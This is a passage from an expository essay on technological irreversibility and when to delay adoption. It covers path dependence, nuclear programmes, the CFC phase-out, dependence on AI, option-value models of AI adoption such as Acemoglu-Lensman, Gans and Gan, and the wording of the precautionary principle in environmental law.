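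Liebowitz and Margolis call it efficient to stay with a bad choice if escaping it would cost more than it gains. Paul David, the economic historian who had made QWERTY famous, objected in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) that this test excuses a bad choice because of the cost of escaping it, which a different choice at the start might have avoided. One of his examples is the software that threatened to fail in the year 2000. Repairing it was sensible by then, but earlier decisions had created the expense. David also doubts that foresight helps much with new technologies. Neither side in the video contest foresaw how important film rental would become. Puffert makes the same point about Arthur's model, in which nobody has a reason to pay for B if customers and suppliers mistakenly expect A to stay ahead.

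The dispute matters less for reversibility than for economics, because Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often make reasonable choices that later prove regrettable and expensive to change. That is enough for the stopping condition to fail. But their evidence suggests that a technology with a single owner may be easier to redirect, because the owner can bear the cost of moving everyone at once, though the owner may not want to. David advises governments to delay commitments until they have more information, and not to try to pick the winner themselves.

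### Nuclear power in India, France and the United States

The customers in Arthur's model choose by benefit alone, but real technologies also depend on laws, organisations and ideas. Bergen's comparison of the three nuclear programmes from 1945 to 1980 includes all of these. In his account, a technology becomes harder to stop as its equipment, its institutions and the beliefs that justify it come to support one another. People can break this cycle if some of these elements conflict and opponents have the information and authority to exploit the conflict.

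| | India | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the programme | A government department under the prime minister | Two state bodies with different aims | Private companies under a federal commission |
| Where a challenge could come from | Almost nowhere | Inside the state | Courts, regulators and investors |
| Result by 1980 | The programme continued | A new reactor design, then rapid growth | Applications for new plants had stopped |
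| Nuclear share of electricity, early 2010s | About 4% | Over 75% | About 19% |

India's nuclear programme followed a plan that the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed in 1954. Its first reactors would produce plutonium, a second generation would use the plutonium as fuel, and a third would run on thorium, which India has in large quantities. Each phase gave a reason to build the next. The plan also suited a newly independent country that wanted to rely on its own engineers. From the 1950s to the 1980s, nuclear research took about a quarter of the national research budget. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from civil reactors, and other countries then cooperated less, which strengthened the case for self-reliance.

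France's atomic energy commission wanted reactors to produce plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. The state utility, EDF, prevailed over it partly by designing the non-nuclear parts of its own reactors, which let it favour efficient power generation. EDF also persuaded others to judge reactors by the price of their electricity rather than by whether their design was French, which made it possible to choose the American-based design. But the commission kept control of most of the fuel cycle, including the plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, so civil and military uses remained connected there.

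The American programme depended on private companies, which would build reactors only if they expected to make money. This reliance on private money helped the programme grow quickly but later brought it to a halt. For years the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. It held back a 1964 revision of a safety study, partly because the higher estimates of risk would have hurt the industry. Criticism of this double role led to the commission's abolition in 1974 and to a separate safety regulator, whose stricter rules raised costs. Orders had already dropped by 1973, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 confirmed the doubts about safety.

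Differences in who could challenge each programme fit these results better than differences in programme size. India's programme was the hardest of the three to stop, yet decades later reactors supplied only about 4% of the country's electricity. Three cases can't rule out other explanations, however. Bergen also left out Italy and Germany, which did abandon nuclear power after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, because neither had really developed its own technology.

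Bergen concludes that the stable routines, rules and organisations people need to get useful work out of a technology also make it hard to stop. For example, the nuclear industry would probably never have built a reactor if investors had expected it to close at any moment.

### Uninvention and phase-out

Companies completed two new reactors in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, so the American halt was not final. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) questions the common claim that a technology can't be uninvented, because the knowledge of how to make it remains. It examines nuclear weapons, for which the claim seems most obvious. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by doing the work and pass on in person.

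The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb underestimated how much tacit knowledge the work required. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not expected to be hard. If all design work stopped and the last designers had no successors, a later government would have to reinvent much of what they knew, and nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

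A nuclear bomb would be easier to reinvent than it was to invent, because later designers would already know that it can work, which the first designers did not know for certain. Losing the skills to build one would delay rearmament without preventing it, although a delay of several years could give other countries time to respond. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the fading of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meaning that people attach to the weapons.

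Countries have also phased out technologies while the knowledge of how to make them remained widely available. The best example is CFCs and the other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have ended about 99% of their production and use of the substances it controls. Any competent chemical company could still make CFCs, but few have a reason to. The rules were easier to enforce because relatively few companies produced the chemicals, and those companies were able to develop substitutes. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and members restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

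The phase-out also shows that the effects of a technology can last long after its use is stopped. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and according to the protocol's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over the Antarctic is not expected to return to its 1980 state until around 2066. The ban also had to be enforced. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of one banned CFC. Other scientists traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities took action. Some of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

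Losing tacit knowledge would do less to stop the use of AI models than the making of bombs. Training a leading model takes skills that a team could lose, but the finished weights are a file, and people can run a copy without knowing how to train one. A phase-out would therefore have to rely mostly on rules and substitutes.

### Dependence on AI

AI combines features from both ends of Collingridge's scale. The data centres are large, expensive and tied to electricity grids, but a customer can start using a hosted model in an afternoon and cancel just as quickly. The customer's difficulty in stopping comes mainly from what has changed since it started using the model, including the skills of its staff.

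Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs that experienced doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at colonoscopy after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths which can become cancerous. In examinations carried out without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. If the doctors' own skill did decline, the centres could still switch the system off, but that would not restore their earlier performance.

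Skills can also fail to develop in the first place. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Among those with the assistant, participants who asked it for explanations tended to learn more. The test came straight after a short task, so the result is weak evidence about skills over a whole career.

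Users can also become dependent on a particular supplier. Many companies use AI through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In 2025 the British competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the country's cloud market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to fees for moving data out and to technical differences between providers. These findings concern cloud computing in general, and switching between AI models on the same cloud can be much easier.

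Suppliers can also find it hard to withdraw a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, with GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI could technically have kept it switched off, but in little more than a year since its release, it had gained a group of users with an interest in keeping it. The company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

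More competition would make it easier for a company to leave a supplier, but it would not help the company stop using AI if its staff can no longer do the work without it.

### Many reversible steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control over their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions can keep running with less reason to respond to people. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

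"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the changes AI makes to the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics, and AI-generated media can alter what voters want. People who hope to correct the economy through the state, or the state through public opinion, may then have lost influence over all three. The paper argues that this loss could become permanent.

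Steps that are each reversible can add up to a change that isn't. For example, a tax authority with 100 offices might hand over its casework to AI one office at a time. If the first office ran into trouble, managers could borrow experienced staff from the other 99. They could do the same for the tenth or the fiftieth office, with a little more difficulty. After the hundredth, there would be no experienced staff left to borrow or to train new hires. An assessor who asked each time whether that office could return to human casework would have approved nearly every step.

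One objection, similar to Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, is that people who can see that they are losing control have a reason to stop, and AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn them and help them coordinate. This would help the tax authority, which has one management, but the objection is less convincing for competing companies. An honest AI adviser might correctly tell each company that it will lose business if it keeps its human staff while its rivals replace theirs, and all of them would then automate. To prevent this, they would need an agreement or a law, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people's ability to obtain one may be shrinking at the same time.

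Another objection is that when machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, people found other work, and many gained political rights over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI might also take over the new jobs, but that would require AI to replace human work far more completely than earlier machines did, which the studies of doctors and programmers do not establish. People could also keep power without being economically necessary. Pensioners keep the vote when they stop working, and owners of capital need not work at all. Much then depends on whether such rights would survive if nearly everyone relied on them and few people had any other bargaining power.

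The argument is also hard to test because it doesn't specify when reversal becomes impossible. Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring measures such as how much economic output comes from AI. The tax authority could act more directly by keeping ten offices where people still handle ordinary cases. It would give up a tenth of the savings but retain staff who could train others.

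## The value of keeping a choice open

A tax authority that keeps ten offices staffed by people spends money every year to keep open a choice it may never use. Economists can calculate when this is worthwhile, using a result from two 1974 papers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, dealt more generally with activities that irreversibly damage the environment.

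Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then compare costs and benefits. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are neutral about risk and value a coin toss for 0 or 10 euros the same as a certain 5. If better information is on its way, they should commit to less now. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

### Deploying now or waiting

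Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a new technology, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. In the first period it pays 10 million euros. In the second it either pays another 10 million, with probability 0.7, or causes a loss of 40 million, with probability 0.3. The government finds out which before the second period begins. Leaving out interest and counting in millions, deploying now is worth

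10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 10 + 7 − 12 = 5

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend deployment because 5 is more than nothing, but it leaves out the option of waiting. If the government waits, it gives up the first 10, learns whether the technology is harmless, and deploys in the second period only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 5 for deploying immediately.

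The government collects the second-period gain from a harmless technology under either plan, so that gain makes no difference to the choice. Waiting costs the first-period benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 12. If *B* is the first-period benefit, *p* the probability of harm and *L* the loss, waiting is better whenever

*p* × *L* > *B*

With a loss of 40 and a benefit of 10, the probability of harm has to exceed 25%. A government that could only estimate this probability as between 10% and 50% could not use the calculation to decide. The method therefore needs the probabilities that Stirling found missing under uncertainty.

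### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the gain from leaving a choice open when information that could change the choice will arrive later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the difference between two values of waiting, one for a decision-maker who expects to learn something and one for a decision-maker who does not:

quasi-option value = *V*(wait, with learning) − *V*(wait, without learning)

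Let *G* be the second-period payoff from deploying, which is either +10 or −40, and let E stand for the average over the possible outcomes. The government receives nothing in the first period if it waits, so the two values are

*V*(wait, with learning) = E[max(0, *G*)] = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

*V*(wait, without learning) = max(0, E[*G*]) = max(0, 7 − 12) = 0

The two lines differ only in when the average is taken. A government that learns can pick the better action for each outcome before averaging the results, while one that does not learn must pick a single action based on the average across all outcomes. Quasi-option value is 7 here, and it can never be negative because a decision-maker can always ignore new information.

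Under Traeger's rule, the government should deploy now only if the net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, which is the gain from being free to deploy later even if no news arrives. The simple option value would be positive if, say, the technology were sure to become profitable next year. In this example it is zero, because deploying in the second period without news would lose 5 on average. The net present value of 5 is less than the quasi-option value of 7, so the government should wait.

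Economists who study business investment use another measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in a 1994 book. It is the amount that the option to postpone adds to the value of the better choice between deploying now and never deploying, which here is 7 − 5 = 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two measures relate, and Traeger worked out exactly how they differ. Any positive value of the Dixit-Pindyck measure is a reason to postpone, so confusing the two measures can reverse a decision. An analyst who treated the 2 as an extra cost of deploying now would wrongly recommend deployment, because 5 still exceeds 2.

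Sunstein later used option value to interpret legal rules about irreversible harm, although it covers only lost flexibility, the first of his two conceptions.

### The price of withdrawal

If the government could withdraw the technology at no cost as soon as it learned of the harm, deploying now would be worth 10 + 7 = 17, because the loss would never occur. Waiting would still be worth 7. If withdrawal costs *c*, deploying now is worth 17 − 0.3*c*, which is more than 7 as long as *c* is below about 33. In general, deploying now is worth more than waiting if *c* is less than *B* divided by *p*.

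| Withdrawal | Does the government learn the truth in between? | Deploying now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | 17 | 7 | Deploy |
| Costs 20 | Yes | 11 | 7 | Deploy |
| Costs 36 | Yes | 6.2 | 7 | Wait |
| Impossible | Yes | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| Impossible | No | 5 | 0 | Deploy |

Reversibility can therefore be enough to decide a case, even when it is only partial. The government can deploy a technology even if withdrawing it would cost 20, half of the loss that withdrawal would prevent.

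*c* has to cover both of Bergen's conditions. If switching the technology off costs 5, but it has already done irreparable harm worth 30 by then, *c* is 35 and the government should wait. When an off switch meets only the stopping condition, counting only the cost of using it can greatly understate *c*.

The table also shows how much the government could spend on designing a technology to be reversible. If withdrawal is impossible, the government does best by waiting, and receives 7. With free withdrawal it receives 17, so it could spend up to 10 beforehand to make withdrawal free. It could spend up to 4 on a design that leaves a withdrawal cost of 20.

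In the last row, the government learns nothing, so a delay would only postpone the same decision, and irreversibility gives it no reason to wait. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis therefore treats the chance to learn as a third necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

An imperfect test may also reveal too little to justify waiting for it. Suppose the government waits for a safety test that never raises a false alarm but misses one in six harmful technologies. The expected loss from those it misses is 0.3 × 1/6 × 40 = 2, which reduces the value of waiting from 7 to 5, the same as deploying at once. Waiting is therefore better only if the test catches more than five in six harmful technologies.

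### When the irreversibility effect fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for a single all-or-nothing project. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions need modifying if people can choose how much to develop. Early choices can then affect later ones in ways other than ruling them out.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for when better information should reduce early commitment. The worked example satisfies it. Suppose the government learns before the second period whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmless, early deployment makes no difference in that period, since a government that waited will now deploy. If it is harmful, the early deployer is worse off by 40, so the expected disadvantage is 0.3 × 40 = 12. Without learning, a government that waited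 would do nothing and receive 0, while the early deployer could expect −5, a disadvantage of 5. Learning therefore raises the expected disadvantage of early deployment from 5 to 12. The first-period benefit of 10 outweighs the smaller figure but not the larger, so the government should deploy early only if it will not learn more by waiting.

Epstein's condition concerns how the marginal value of early commitment varies with beliefs. If that value is a concave function of the probabilities, better information calls for less early commitment, because it spreads beliefs out and so lowers the average marginal value. If the function is convex, better information calls for more. If it is neither, the answer depends on the case.

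Expecting better information later can be a reason to use more of a resource now. Suppose a town pumps water from an underground reservoir of unknown size, which hydrologists will measure in five years. The measurement will help the town use the remaining water better, which is a reason to save more now. But it will also let the town start rationing in time if the reservoir is small, so pumping more today is less dangerous than if the shortage came as a surprise. Which effect is stronger depends on how people value an even supply.

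Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product whose possible harm depends on the total amount people consume over time. For a standard family of preferences, the prospect of better science justifies less consumption now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much a future gamble makes them save. With the most common form of these preferences, the condition holds if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Economists often assume a higher coefficient, in which case the same prospect can justify consuming more now. Irreversibility adds a reason to consume less now, but it may not be enough to justify doing so.

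*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It finds that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

Spending on protection can be irreversible too. Suppose a government can spend 12 million euros on pollution filters that have no other use and no resale value. There is a 30% chance that the pollution is dangerous, and scientists will know in a year. If the government waits, it will have to buy the filters only in the dangerous case, but by then a year of pollution will have caused some permanent damage. If that damage amounts to 10 million euros, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (12 + 10) = 6.6 million,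 which is less than the 12 million cost of buying now. If it amounts to 40 million, the expected cost of waiting is 15.6 million. The government should wait if the permanent damage is below 28 million and buy the filters now if it is above.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this conflict for pollution that builds up over time. The persistence of the pollution strengthens the case for early control only if people might later want to remove what they have already emitted. If they could correct the problem just by emitting less, the irreversibility that matters is the money sunk in control equipment, which favours waiting. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, likewise distinguishes the sunk costs of a policy from the sunk benefits of preventing damage, and neither is always larger. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning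 for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) adds the speed of learning. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

These exceptions limit what an assessor can infer from irreversibility alone. The case for holding back a new technology is strongest when the harm would be large and lasting, the benefits of a year's use are modest, and restrictions are easy to lift. If the restriction would itself be harmful and hard to reverse, as when a country gives up an industry and its skilled workers, the assessor has to compare two irreversible choices.

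### A model of AI adoption across an economy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) respond to calls to slow AI by applying this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and any sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, where it may be impossible to roll back the use of language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

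Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, because more capable tools do more harm when misused. They further assume that society learns with time alone, so each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this second assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

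A sector should switch once

gain in output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is its yearly rate of arrival if it is, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes all future damage plus the output the old technology would have produced, minus what the new one still produces. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model. If *η* were zero, the right-hand side would be zero, and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive.

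Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. The chance of being trapped in a disaster therefore starts at 0.5% a year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). They vary the damage from one to five times a sector's output, discount the future at 4% a year, and assume that the old technology's productivity grows by 2% a year.

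If the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, the loss from being stuck is worth about 336 years of present output for the most dangerous sector. Half a per cent of that is 1.7 years of output, far more than the small yearly gain from switching early. The gain slowly grows and the feared disaster becomes less likely, so adoption spreads from the safer sectors to the more dangerous ones, reaching all of them after about 40 years. If productivity grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

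A technology that brings faster growth can warrant slower adoption. Faster growth makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future, and it also makes the damage from a disaster grow faster. Under the paper's rule and numbers, the safest sectors should still switch sooner with fast growth, after about 9 years rather than about 18, and adoption falls behind the slow-growth case only later. Faster growth also favours faster adoption in a sector where the damage would be smaller than the output it gets from the new technology.

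The size of these delays depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. A stream of damage that grows with the technology is worth about 71 times its first year's damage if the gap is 1.4 percentage points, and 500 times if it is 0.2 points. The model also assumes that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. A sector that could get out after ten years of expensive work would face a much smaller loss, just as a finite withdrawal cost changed the decision in the example. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore better read as an illustration than as a forecast, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

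In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected harm to others, which makes it higher in sectors that are less likely to be able to switch back. A sector that could always switch back would pay nothing. A uniform tax works less well because it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, spreading disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the company might adopt early when it should adopt late. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" that would make the most dangerous sectors wait until a set date and let less dangerous ones choose freely.

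### If people learn only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone brings information. Gans argues that Acemoglu and Lensman assume such "lab learning", while many harms of AI may be discovered only through learning by doing.

In the worked example, if only deployment reveals whether the technology is harmful, a government that waits will know no more in the second period than in the first. It would expect to lose 5 by deploying then, so it would never deploy, and waiting is worth 0. Deploying now is worth 5 if withdrawal is impossible and 17 if it is free. Deploying now is therefore better than waiting in both cases, and its advantage is greatest when the technology is easiest to withdraw.

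Gans's own model is less favorable to early deployment because harm can also occur in the first period. With the same numbers, full deployment loses 5 on average in that period. If adoption is reversible, the government can stop after bad news and continue after good news, which adds 7 and brings the expected total to 2. It should deploy despite the expected initial loss because of what it will learn. If adoption is irreversible, the expected total is −10, and no smaller initial deployment has an expected result above zero. The government should then reject the technology, which differs from waiting because no further information will arrive.

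Gans compares early adoption with what a government would do if it expected to learn nothing. In the table, an optimistic government is one that, based on what it knows today, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn about the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
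| In the laboratory | Unchanged | Slower for an optimist, unchanged for a pessimist |

Gans thinks laboratory learning works if a process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs or building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, generative AI might weaken students' motivation by making assessment harder, but give them new ways to learn in the longer term. A summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

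Many AI harms cannot be neatly sorted into those that can be discovered while waiting to deploy a technology and those that can be discovered only by using it. Shen and Tamkin could measure an AI assistant's effect on learning in a short experiment, but the drop in detection rates among Polish doctors was discovered only because their centres had put the system into routine use. Delayed effects are a problem both for the view that waiting reveals harms and for the view that use does. Manufacturers sold CFCs for more than four decades before chemists predicted the harm on theoretical grounds. Waiting would not have revealed it either unless someone had thought to study the upper atmosphere.

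Gans also recommends policies that reduce damage after the fact, and public support for a variety of AI designs so that there are alternatives if the leading one proves harmful. A government gains less from discovering harms early if it can repair more of the damage later.

### How much a pilot can teach

A government can also run a pilot instead of deploying everywhere or waiting. Suppose a pilot in a tenth of the country reveals whether the technology is harmful. The government earns 1 in the first period. If the technology is harmless, the government expands it to the whole country and earns 10. If it is harmful, the government is left with a tenth of the full loss, which is 4. The pilot is worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, nearly as much as waiting for free information.

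Gans's model instead assumes that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of adoption, so a pilot in a tenth of the country would reveal a harmful technology only 10% of the time. Finding no harm would then be weak evidence of safety, and the government should not expand the pilot. The values below apply each assumption to the worked example when nobody can reverse deployment.

| Share deployed at first | Value if any pilot reveals the truth | Value if the chance of noticing harm equals the share |
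|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 92% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the pilot should be as small as possible. In the second, the best first step covers about 92% of the country. Starting small is therefore better suited to harms that affect individual users, such as bad medical advice, than to effects on a whole labour market or an election.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that adopt AI while the models keep improving. A company that deploys at once sinks money into a system built around today's model. If it waits, it keeps its freedom to choose but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. If it runs a pilot, it learns this for a limited sum and leaves the main decision open. Citing earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, the paper cautions that a series of decisions counts as an option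 only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later, which excludes a pilot that nobody is prepared to end.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies' quiet periods, small patches and rarer changes of direction as options that differ in cost and reversibility. A patch is cheap and reversible, so a company can issue one on weaker evidence than it would need for a costly change of direction.

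### Rivals and the cost of time

The two-period example assumes a single decision-maker, whose option stays open for as long as it waits, but a company often has rivals. If a competitor might take the whole market in the meantime, the company's value of waiting falls from 7 to 7 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability of losing the market. Once *r* exceeds about 29%, the company does better by deploying at once. The public does not share this reason to hurry, because it makes little difference to a harmed user which company sold the product. Competition can therefore remove a company's reason to wait even when waiting would still benefit the public.

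Waiting also becomes less attractive as the benefits of early use increase. In the worked example, raising the first-period benefit from 10 to 13 is enough to make deployment the better choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts great weight on such benefits for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In that comparison, a long delay is a grave loss, and the patient may accept a high risk.

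In the models so far, information either arrives by itself or comes from use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that safety has to come from research, and that nobody knows how productive this research is. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control, and to limit the delay so that a rival does not catch up.

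In Gan's main scenario, the unprotected risk from the most advanced model is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This would take about 17 months at the assumed productivity if the company devoted all its computing power to the research. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the scenario permits 12 months of delay, for a total of 30. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep the risk under the cap without exceeding the permitted delay. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. But it illustrates a general condition, which is that extra time has protective value only if the research done in it yields protection.

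The regulator in these models has to know how learning works before it can choose the right pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) drop this requirement. According to Gan's summary, they find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways society might learn about a technology's dangers. A regulator that can't tell whether Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans have the better account of learning could still set such a limit and adjust it as evidence comes in, but it would give up the higher average gains possible if it knew which account was right.

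## Irreversible harm in the precautionary principle

An analyst needs at least a rough probability of harm to calculate the value of waiting. Legislators and treaty negotiators seldom have one. Since 1969, they have instead written rules into environmental law that require officials to take an extra step when an action threatens irreversible damage. That step ranges from describing the damage in a report to forbidding the action.

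### The wording of five legal texts

The oldest of the main texts, the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to 2025), requires U.S. federal agencies to write an impact statement before major actions. The UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in 1982, and governments agreed on the Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention in 1992. France added an Environment Charter to its constitution in 2005. Of the three international texts, only the climate convention is a binding treaty.

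| Text | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 102 | A major federal action will significantly affect the environment | The agency lists the irreversible commitments of resources that the action involves |
| World Charter, paragraph 11 | An activity is likely to cause irreversible damage to nature | People must avoid the activity |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | There are threats of serious or irreversible damage | Scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
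| Climate convention, Article 3.3 | The same | The same, and parties "should take precautionary measures" |
| French Charter, Article 5 | Damage could be serious and irreversible, though science is uncertain | Authorities assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures |

The American clause refers to "irreversible and irretrievable" commitments. The US Forest Service calls a commitment irreversible if the resource is gone for good, like mined ore, and irretrievable if people cannot use it for a time, like timber that could have grown on land used as a ski slope. Since 2023 the clause has covered only "Federal resources". The earlier version, in the notes to *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, covered resources of any kind.

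An agency may make irreversible commitments, but it has to list them while it can still decide against them. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the government needed an environmental impact statement before it sold oil and gas leases that gave up its power to forbid drilling, but not before it sold leases that kept that power.

The World Charter sets a much stricter test, which few new technologies would pass. If an activity poses a significant risk to nature, its proponents have to show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage, and if nobody fully understands the possible effects, the activity should not proceed.

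*The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) observes that most later versions of the principle follow Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but does not require any particular action. A government violates it by postponing a measure because the science is unsettled, but may not violate it by postponing the measure because the money is needed for hospitals. *The Precautionary Principle*, a study of energy and climate law, quotes Article 3.3 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which has similar wording but uses "should" where Rio uses "shall".

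### "Serious or irreversible" and "serious and irreversible"

If the precautionary principle applies to "serious or irreversible" harm, it covers serious but repairable damage to a landscape from mining, the irreversible but trivial loss of a tiny forest, and the extinction of a species, which is both serious and irreversible. If it applies only to "serious and irreversible" harm, it covers just the extinction.

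Under "or", a serious harm meets the condition whether or not anyone can undo it, so irreversibility matters only for harms that are not serious. Read literally, that phrase would let the tiny forest trigger the precautionary principle. The French wording uses "and", so a serious harm meets the condition only if people cannot repair it. This gives irreversibility more influence over the cases that matter most.

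A stricter condition can also support a stronger consequence. Under New South Wales biodiversity law, an impact that is both serious and irreversible can require outright refusal of a proposal. According to *Guidance to assist a decision-maker to determine a serious and irreversible impact* (NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment, 2019), an impact qualifies if it is likely to add significantly to the extinction risk of a threatened species or ecological community that is declining rapidly, has a very small population, lives in a very small area or is unlikely to respond to conservation work. One plant at risk is the Megalong Valley bottlebrush, whose only known location covers 8 square kilometres.

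The authority must refuse an ordinary development that would have such an impact. If the state has classed the project as significant, the authority only has to take the impact into account and consider further ways to reduce it. The same irreversible loss of the shrub could therefore stop a small housing development but not a major infrastructure project, because the state is willing to accept the loss for projects it considers important enough.

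### How a court applies the condition

The best-known judicial account of "serious or irreversible" comes from *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). Bateman and Cashmere (2006) describe the background in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*. Telstra, a telecommunications company, wanted to put two mobile phone antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney. Residents feared that the radiation would harm their health. The council's officers recommended approval, but the council refused, and Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh.

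Preston, the court's chief judge, held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage.

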